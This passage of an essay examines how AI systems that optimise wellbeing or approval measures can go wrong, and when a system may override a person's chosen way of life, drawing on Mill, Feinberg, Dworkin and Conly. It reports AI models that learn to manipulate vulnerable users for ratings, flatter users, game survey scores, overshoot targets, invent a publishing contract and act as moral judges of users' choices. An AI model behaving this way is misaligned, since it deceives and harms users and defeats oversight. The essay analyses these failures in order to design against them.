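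In a related experiment later in 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users for better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. The users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often this happens to real people. But the result is a good reason not to rely on tests with average users.

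In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, flattery may have raised what people expected of one another. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the flattered group, the difference was only 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to their lower satisfaction with real-life contact. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them.

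That analysis can't prove that standards changed, because something else could have affected both measures. If they did change, the flattering chatbot gained an advantage even though friends and family behaved no differently. A company that optimised return visits would benefit from this, even if no one intended it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6 per cent chose to keep using the flattering one, mostly because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

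Changing someone's standards isn't always manipulation. A therapist may help a perfectionist accept ordinary work, and the patient may be much happier for it, but the patient has asked for this and knows what the therapist is doing. An app could meet the same condition by telling the woman that two friends might be enough and asking whether she wants to discuss it. Its designers should also stop counting a change in her standard as progress, so that the app isn't rewarded for persuading her.

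### Whether floors and setpoints help

A system that maximises a wellbeing measure is always rewarded for a higher reading, so it has an incentive to exploit the measure however well people are doing. A floor removes that incentive once the reading reaches it. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (Gao, Schulman and Hilton) gives some indirect support for floors, since a system that stops optimising the proxy before the true score peaks avoids the decline that follows. But a designer sees only the proxy and may not know where the peak is.

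No experiment seems to have directly compared floors, setpoints and maximisation as wellbeing targets, but a made-up case can at least show what each would reward. Suppose a system can shift anyone's reported score by up to 30 points, for instance by asking when they are in a good mood, and that this is easier than improving their life. The table shows the scores it would report.

| Person's true score | Maximisation | Floor of 75 | Setpoint of 75 |
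|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 75 | 75 |
| 65 | 95 | 75 | 75 |
| 80 | 100 | 80 | 75 |
| 90 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Total distortion | 90 | 35 | 55 |

The floor reduces the distortion from 90 points to 35 and leaves the scores of two of the four people undistorted. This is an advantage, especially if most users are doing well. But all the remaining distortion affects the two people who most need help, and because everyone now appears to be at 75 or above, nobody will come to help them. The setpoint is worse than the floor here because the system also gains by lowering the scores of people who are doing well.

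Software may also fail to stay at a setpoint. In 2025 Roland Pihlakas and Sruthi Kuriakose gave language models simple simulated tasks, such as keeping a quantity near a target. The models often managed this at first, but in longer runs they began to increase the quantity without limit. These were older models and artificial tasks, but a designer shouldn't assume that a system will stop at a target just because it was instructed to.

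A minimum standard for living conditions is harder to meet by persuasion than a minimum level of satisfaction, because the council's system can't repair the lift in Viktor's building by talking to him. The system could still close the repair request without sending anyone, so someone has to check the lift.

A system that is trying to raise a survey score shouldn't choose whom to ask, when to ask them or how to word the question. A separate team could survey a random sample of users, including people who have stopped using the product, since a service can raise its average by driving unhappy people away. The team could also keep some measures out of training. *Optimising for Flourishing* suggests that falling scores could serve as an early warning of harm, and a measure is more reliable for that purpose if no system has been optimising it.

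A company that uses an independent survey to decide which version to release is still optimising for the survey's results to some extent. But errors are much less likely to accumulate when choosing among four versions a year than when training on millions of ratings. Combining a floor with independent measurement is therefore more promising than relying on either alone.

### What the makers of ChatGPT and Claude promise

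The companies' published guidelines don't treat immediate approval as a sufficient target. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. It tells Claude not to flatter people, or encourage them to keep using it when that isn't good for them. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming. If a user depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

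OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, also tell its models not to be sycophantic. In October 2025 the company added a section on users' ties to other people, which tells models not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

These rules are sensible, but a written rule has limited influence if training rewards something else. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery when the company released the update it had to withdraw. Outsiders therefore need to know what the companies measure.

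In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. In OpenAI's automated tests on difficult conversations about emotional reliance, an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 97 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. These tests assess the model's replies, so they can't show whether users became less dependent.

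In a January 2026 study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic and academic co-authors found signs of severe reliance or dependency in roughly one in 2,500. Users also tended to give higher ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions, which is further evidence against training on ratings alone.

University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* summarises another Anthropic report, in which health and wellness made up 27 per cent of requests for personal guidance, careers 26 per cent and relationships 12 per cent. Some users said they were asking Claude because they couldn't afford a professional. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the same research found that flattery was most common in conversations about relationships.

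Counts of conversations can't show what happens to a person over time, but a trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in March 2025 followed 981 people for four weeks. People who chose to use ChatGPT more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but lonely people may have chosen to use it more. *Optimising for Flourishing* points out that the trial also had no group that stayed off chatbots, so it couldn't compare using one with not using one.

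## When a person's chosen way of life should outweigh a minimum level

A minimum standard for food or housing doesn't depend on what anyone says. This makes it hard to game, but it also means the standard can get in the way of people who knowingly live below it. Someone who fasts for religious reasons may understand how fasting affects their health and still think it worthwhile.

### Three people and four rules

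Suppose a town's support service uses a system that scores residents from 0 to 10 on health, companionship and progress towards their own aims. The minimum is 4 for health and 4 for companionship. Amir fasts because of his beliefs, Bea is isolated against her will, and Chen wants to build a boat.

| Person | Health | Company | Own aims | What the system can do | Change in total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
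| Amir | 3 | 7 | 9 | Interrupt the fast: health rises to 5, aims fall to 5 | −2 |
| Bea | 7 | 2 | 5 | Arrange visits: company rises to 4 | +2 |
| Chen | 7 | 7 | 4 | Find a workshop: aims rise to 9 | +5 |

The system can act for only one person at a time, and its rule determines the order in which it helps people. A fixed floor applies whatever the person wants, while a waivable floor applies unless the person has validly declined it. A weighted sum adds the three scores, here with equal weights. A fourth rule counts only people's own aims.

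| Rule | Order in which the system acts | Result for Amir |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | Bea, Amir, Chen | The system interrupts his fast |
| Waivable floor | Bea, Chen | He keeps fasting |
| Weighted sum | Chen, Bea | He keeps fasting |
| Own aims only | Chen | He keeps fasting |

Both floor rules put Bea first because she is two points below the floor and Amir is only one point below. The other two rules put Chen first, which treats a boat as more urgent than loneliness and is therefore open to Scanlon's objection about the monument.

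The visits could also raise Bea's aims score, since she wants company, but by at most five points, from 5 to 10. Under the own-aims rule, that would only tie her with Chen.

Changing the weights doesn't fix the problem with the sum. Bea comes first only if a point of company counts more than two and a half times as much as a point of aims. If health gets the same weight as company, Amir's two extra points of health outweigh the four points of aims he loses, and the system interrupts his fast. The designer could protect him by giving health a lower weight, but then a man who is hungry because he has no money would also wait behind Chen, since two points of health would count for less than Chen's five points of aims. The weights apply to everyone with a low health score, whether or not they chose it.

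That leaves the two floor rules, which differ only in Amir's case. The dispute is about acting against his wishes, not about offering him a meal, which he can refuse. Software could act against his wishes without force, for example by silencing his prayer reminders or telling his relatives that he is unwell and should eat.

Such methods still count as paternalism. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) limited the term roughly to interference with liberty, but his later entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers a husband who hides sleeping pills from his depressed wife.

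### Mill's case for leaving people alone

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. People may argue with Amir and even press unwanted advice on him, but the decision is his.

Mill thought that outsiders would usually get such decisions wrong. Amir cares more about his own life than almost anyone else does, and he knows far better what fasting means to him. An outsider has only general presumptions, such as a health floor of 4, which may be false or may not fit his case. Mill also doubted that majorities would stop at preventing real harm, because people easily mistake their own distaste for evidence that something is bad for others. One of his examples was Spain, where the law at the time allowed only Catholic public worship.

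This freedom covers only conduct that mainly concerns the person. Mill wouldn't have punished a man just for being drunk, but he would have punished a policeman who was drunk on duty. If Amir drives a school bus, his employer can keep him from driving while he is faint with hunger.

Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that outsiders who interfere are often mistaken about what is good for a person. This creates only a presumption against interfering, because outsiders are sometimes right. Mill himself accepted, in his writing on economics, that people judge poorly when they commit irrevocably to something they haven't yet experienced. The second argument is that choosing how to live is part of being a person, so overriding Amir's choice would wrong him even if it improved his health.

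The argument from the value of choosing is stronger, but it permits some paternalism. If choice matters so much, others may have grounds to stop someone from destroying their own ability to choose. Mill held that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void for this reason. A fast that was likely to damage Amir's brain would raise the same concern, but one that left him thin and tired would not.

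### Whether the choice is really the person's own

Mill also imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows the danger and still wants to cross, he may.

Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, turned this into a general test. The state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their choice is substantially non-voluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Voluntariness comes in degrees, and ignorance, compulsion, drink, excitement and immaturity all reduce it.

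Feinberg illustrates the test with a patient who asks a doctor for a harmful drug. If the patient insists that the drug is harmless, he is mistaken about a medical fact, and the state may stop him because he doesn't mean to take something harmful. If he says that he wants to be harmed, the request is so strange that the state may presume something is wrong, unless he can convince an impartial panel otherwise. If he says that the pleasure is worth the risk, that could be a considered philosophy of life, and Feinberg thinks a state that could declare such convictions "sick" would inevitably misuse the power. Amir's case is most like this last one, though his reason is devotion rather than pleasure.

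Philosophers call Feinberg's position soft paternalism, in contrast to hard paternalism, which would override even a fully voluntary choice. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg later adjusted the test to require a more voluntary choice when the harm is graver and less reversible. Amir would need little evidence that his choice is voluntary to fast one day a week, but much more to continue a fast that could permanently damage his heart.

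Arneson thinks Feinberg puts too much weight on voluntariness. Being careful is neither necessary nor sufficient for living well. A driver who races down a foggy road on impulse may be acting fully in character, so it is odd to say that the choice isn't his. Arneson's hardest case is a young man who wants to end his life over a disappointment, although he knows he would get over it. If his decision is voluntary enough, Feinberg's view implies that nobody may stop him, which Arneson finds plainly wrong.

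Most people would agree with Arneson about the young man. The young man's case is a good reason to intervene in a crisis, but it is much less relevant to Amir, who has organised his life around his beliefs for years and expects to go on living.

### Insurance against bad decisions

Dworkin bases his answer on consent. Odysseus ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he heard the Sirens, so they did not wrong him by refusing to untie him. Dworkin suggests that rational people who know they can be ignorant, weak-willed or frightened would agree to some restrictions in advance, as a kind of insurance. They would want protection against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible, and against decisions made under extreme pressure. For suicide, he thinks they would accept a compulsory waiting period but not an absolute ban.

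Some people know they should wear a seat belt and just don't bother, and Dworkin admits to being one of them. A law requiring seat belts makes them do what they already think they should. Someone else might know the risks and insist that the inconvenience is worse. Dworkin is inclined to call this irrational, because it probably conflicts with the person's other plans. But he warns that a dispute about whether someone is rational may really be a dispute about values.

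He also considers what the restriction takes away. A seat belt hardly changes a drive, whereas a ban on mountaineering could remove something central to a climber's life. Interrupting Amir's fast is closer to the ban, since it lowers his score on what he cares about by four points and raises his health score by two. A fixed minimum is therefore much easier to defend when it requires a seat belt than when it interrupts a religious practice.

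Even where people would accept a restriction, Dworkin puts a heavy burden of proof on the authorities. They must show what the harm is and how likely it is, and they must use the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive.

### The case for overriding people

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), Conly defends laws that force people to do what is good for them. If a man is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink, we should knock it out of his hand, even if he refuses to believe us. Conly argues that many ordinary choices are mistakes of the same kind. She would ban cigarettes, because about a fifth of American adults still smoked when she wrote, despite decades of warnings, and she thinks most of them wished they didn't.

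She also rejects the line between voluntary and involuntary choices. People often "sort of know" a risk without vividly imagining it, and there is no clear point when they become informed. She argues that Feinberg can permit sensible protections only by calling many ordinary choices involuntary. She would instead compare the costs and benefits of each intervention, including the burden on the person. She also thinks nudges, which steer people while leaving every option open, are not a good compromise because they manipulate people and still let them choose badly.

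Conly's argument is strong for smokers who want to quit, but not for Amir. She wants to help people reach their own goals, and interrupting the fast would move him away from his. Her argument would apply if he were fasting because he wrongly believed it would cure his diabetes. Feinberg would allow interference in that case too.

In a review also titled *Against Autonomy*, Dworkin objects that many of Conly's examples assume people put health first. Jehovah's Witnesses refuse life-saving blood transfusions, and some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility. Doctors let competent patients refuse treatment even though some refusals are mistakes. Dworkin accepts that these cases aren't typical and that nobody should base policy on them alone. That is a reason to keep a minimum level and allow exceptions to it.

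Arneson makes a better argument for a fixed floor, based on fairness. Some people make good decisions because they were lucky in their genes and upbringing, and they gain little from protection. People who decide badly through no fault of their own tend to be worse off already and could gain a lot from it. A right to refuse protection may therefore mostly benefit people who are already doing well.

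If the town has to choose one rule for everyone, this is a serious objection to letting Amir waive the floor. Laws often have to treat everyone alike because officials can't investigate each person's reasons. An automated system may be able to investigate them.

### When the overriding party is a system with millions of users

Unlike a helmet law, which applies to all motorcyclists whatever their reasons for riding without a helmet, software can record each user's reasons and choice separately. Amir can therefore decline a protection while people who want it keep it. The software can also give more time to users who find the decision difficult. This weakens Arneson's argument, although people who choose badly may also be bad at deciding when to waive a minimum level.

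A system may also have more information than the outsider Mill had in mind. With two years of readings from Amir's wristband, it could detect a heart problem that he can't feel. Mill's claim that people know their own circumstances best is therefore weaker for facts about the body. But the readings can't show how much the fast is worth to him.

Suppose a million users are below a minimum level of wellbeing and ask the system to leave them alone, and 100,000 of them are ill, misinformed or under pressure. If the system judges nine out of ten people correctly, both among those 100,000 and among the rest, it will override the requests of 90,000 people who need help and, by mistake, 90,000 who don't.

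Dworkin adapts a maxim from criminal law to say that it is better for two people to ruin themselves than for one to lose their liberty unjustly. Taken literally, this requires at least two correct overrides for every wrong one. To meet that standard, the system would have to cut its error rate for people who are choosing freely from 10 per cent to 5 per cent.

An automated system would also repeat the same mistake across many people. If one doctor misjudges religious fasting, Amir can see another, but a bad threshold in a widely used system affects everyone below it at once. The error may go undiscovered, because if the system keeps everyone above the floor, there will be no contented people below it to show that the floor was too high. Mill valued "experiments in living" partly because they can reveal such errors.

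Mill's distinction between advice and force is also less reassuring when one adviser reaches millions of people. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with AI can disempower people, describes one pattern in which the AI acted as a moral judge of users' spending, dating, careers and other personal choices. It told them what they "should" and "must" do without asking what they valued. Users repeatedly asked questions such as "is this okay" and often adopted the AI's standards as their own. Nobody forced them, but if one adviser gives millions of people the same instruction and most of them follow it, the effect is much like that of a law that nobody voted on or can challenge in court.

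### Conditions for waiving a floor

If people can waive a minimum level, the system needs a way to distinguish someone like Amir, who has chosen his way of life, from someone who only appears to have chosen. A reasonable standard would require that the person is informed, has real alternatives, can reverse the choice, and was not led to it by deprivation or by the system itself. When a choice meets these conditions, the system should not impose help, but it should still offer it.

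To be informed, Amir must know his health score, what continued fasting is likely to do, and how certain the forecast is. The system can test this by asking him to explain the main risks in his own words. This is more sensible than confronting him constantly with the medical facts, as Feinberg wanted the state to do with smokers. An app that did so every hour would be harassing him. Conly is right that he may still not feel the risks vividly, but a system that required this could keep rejecting his answer until he agreed with it.

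Amir has a real alternative only if he can stop fasting. Like the person in Sen's example who fasts with a full fridge, he needs food he can afford, and he needs to know that nobody will evict or punish him for eating it. The service can often provide this itself by making a meal available every day, whether or not he takes it.

The service should consider whether the waiver and the harm can be reversed. Amir should be able to cancel the waiver at any time and get help at once. He shouldn't be able to sign away that right, for the same reason that slavery contracts are banned. If the harm could be permanent, the service can ask for better evidence that the choice is his, or wait a few days before accepting the waiver. It shouldn't refuse every waiver that involves permanent harm, because the same rule would stop patients from turning down an operation that could prevent such harm.

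The condition about deprivation covers adaptive preferences. If Amir began fasting in a year when he couldn't afford food, and found religious reasons for it afterwards, the service should help him afford food and then ask again whether he wants to fast. If he still does, how the practice began no longer matters much.

Choices that the system has produced are harder to identify. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and sent him to a meeting to sign it. The chatbot had invented both the contract and the meeting, so although the guard made every decision himself, he was choosing a future that didn't exist.

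Ji argues that something similar can happen without any lies. A system that ranks careers or treatments can make one future look realistic and keep people from noticing others, yet they may feel that they chose freely because they had many options. Poorer people are most at risk, since they have less money and fewer trusted advisers to help them recover from a bad choice.

The condition can't require that nobody influenced Amir, because family, friends and religion influence everyone. The system's influence is a special case because the system may benefit from the waiver. If a waiver removes Amir's shortfall from the system's penalty, the system has the same incentive as the app that could persuade a woman to want fewer friends. Mill saw a similar problem with people who run gambling houses. He thought people should generally be free to recommend anything that others are free to do, but he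 was unsure whether this freedom should extend to someone who profits from the advice.

The designer can remove much of the system's incentive to obtain waivers by having someone outside the system record them and ensuring that the system gains nothing from them. If an app has spent months praising Amir for skipping meals, his waiver should not take effect until he has spent some time without that encouragement.

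### A hermit and an endurance athlete

One example is a hermit who lives alone in the hills and has a company score of 1. He lived in a city until he was forty, so he knows what he is giving up. He could leave, because a bus runs to the nearest town twice a week and his sister would be glad to have him. He can therefore waive the minimum level for company, although Bea, who has a higher score, should get help immediately.

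It is less certain that he could reverse his choice, because old friends may move or die and he may find company harder after ten years alone. The service could ask him once a year whether he wants anything to change. His waiver would also be doubtful if he had moved to the hills in the month after his wife's death, or had given up his friends one by one while a chatbot told him that they didn't understand him.

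As *Position* points out, athletes may feel intense discomfort in training along with pride and joy at a personal record, so pain alone is weak evidence that something is wrong. A runner who trains for 100-mile races can usually stop whenever she likes, and a minimum wellbeing level that kept her from racing would resemble a ban on mountaineering. She may still underestimate what the training will do to her knees in twenty years, which is a reason to show her the evidence and ask again if an injury gets worse.

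Her training app could make the waiver invalid. If it rewards her for running every day and she runs on a stress fracture to protect a 200-day streak, the app has helped cause that choice. The first remedy is to change the reward so that rest days don't end the streak.

Even a valid waiver has limits. Suppose the runner becomes confused from heatstroke in the twentieth hour of a race and insists on continuing. Her agreement to run in pain didn't cover running without knowing where she was, and Mill made an exception for people who are delirious. The system can alert a medic without overriding any decision she made with a clear head.

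### Children

A nine-year-old who wants to fast like her uncle can't waive a minimum level of health. She may be able to recite the risks, but she has little experience to help her weigh them, and she depends on adults for any alternative. Almost everyone in this debate, including Mill, accepts some paternalism towards children.

Dworkin explains the limits of parental authority by describing parental restrictions as a wager that the child will later see they were right. This rules out restrictions that serve only the parents. It also means that parents can't simply waive the minimum level for their child, because she might later think they were wrong to let her go hungry.

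Later approval is a risky standard for an automated system, however. A chatbot that talks to a child every day for ten years could help shape the adult who then approves of what it did. It is safer to protect things she will need whatever she comes to value, such as her health, her education and her contact with other people.

Arneson notes that Feinberg doesn't allow an adult's later approval to justify overriding her choice. If a 25-year-old freely takes up smoking, the choice is hers even if she will probably regret it at 50. Children should gain this authority gradually as they grow up. Feinberg points out that even children, after a certain age, need to make decisions to learn how. A 15-year-old could reasonably choose a hard training schedule or a vegetarian diet, with a doctor checking that it isn't doing lasting damage.

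### Members of a group that imposes the hardship

Suppose a woman belongs to a religious community that lets her see only her husband's family. Her company score is 3, and she says she accepts the rule.

Mill discussed a similar case, polygamy among Mormons in his time. He thought it violated the principle of liberty by binding women while freeing men from equal obligations. But he thought the women's consent was as real as in other marriages, since customs everywhere taught women that marriage was the one thing they needed. He concluded that outsiders might send missionaries but shouldn't use force as long as the community let dissatisfied members leave and the people who suffered under its rules hadn't asked for help.

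Mill's answer depends heavily on the freedom to leave. The woman may be legally free to go but have no money, no qualifications and nowhere to sleep, and leaving might mean never seeing her children again. In that case she has no real alternative, so her acceptance isn't a valid waiver of the minimum level. The community can't waive it for her either, because she is the one who loses company.

Her religion shaped her answer, but that alone is no reason to reject it, because Amir's religion shaped his conviction too. Their cases differ because nobody will punish Amir if he eats.

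She can ask for help only if it is safe, so the service should speak to her alone and keep her answer from her family. It could also offer her a bank account in her own name, a course, or a place to stay. If she says in private that she would like to see other people, her position is the same as Bea's. If she has somewhere to go and still prefers to stay, the service should accept that, even if its staff dislike the rule. Her waiver doesn't cover her daughters, because they are children.

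### Whether the conditions let a system reject any choice

A system could misuse each of these conditions to override Amir, on the grounds that he doesn't properly understand the risk, that his upbringing left him no real alternative, or that his conviction must be a symptom of depression. It could even treat his refusal of help as evidence that he isn't thinking clearly. He would then be unable to waive the floor in practice, even though the rules allowed it. Conly's complaint about Feinberg gives this objection some force, since a flexible idea of voluntariness can stretch to cover almost any choice. So does Dworkin's warning about disguised disagreements over values.

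Feinberg gives the best reply, which is that the purpose of an inquiry is to find out "whether the choice really is his", not whether it is wise. People must also be able to rebut the presumption against a strange choice, so the designer has to specify in advance what evidence would be enough, and can't count refusing help against the person. If Amir can explain the risks, has food at home and has fasted for years without encouragement from the app, the inquiry should end.

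When a condition fails, the system should usually fix the specific problem, by giving Amir the missing information or making sure he could eat if he wanted to, and then accept his answer. This follows Dworkin's principle of using the least restrictive alternative, and it leaves the system little to gain from finding fault with his choice. Stopping him by force would be justifiable only in an emergency, such as delirium, and only until he could decide for himself.

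Outsiders can check whether the system applies the conditions fairly. Suppose it rejects 60 per cent of waivers from people who fast for religious reasons and 5 per cent from athletes with the same health scores and similar risks. Unless another difference between the groups explains the gap, the system is probably basing its decisions on their values. An independent panel should be able to see these figures and overturn individual decisions, and users should be able to appeal to the panel directly.

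Feinberg's reply still has a weakness. Someone has to decide which choices are strange enough to investigate, and his test of what a normal person would choose makes it easy for the majority to treat its own habits as normal. Amir may have to explain his religion to a stranger when a marathon runner would not. But if a mistaken suspicion leads to no more than a conversation and an offer of food, Amir can still go home and continue his fast.
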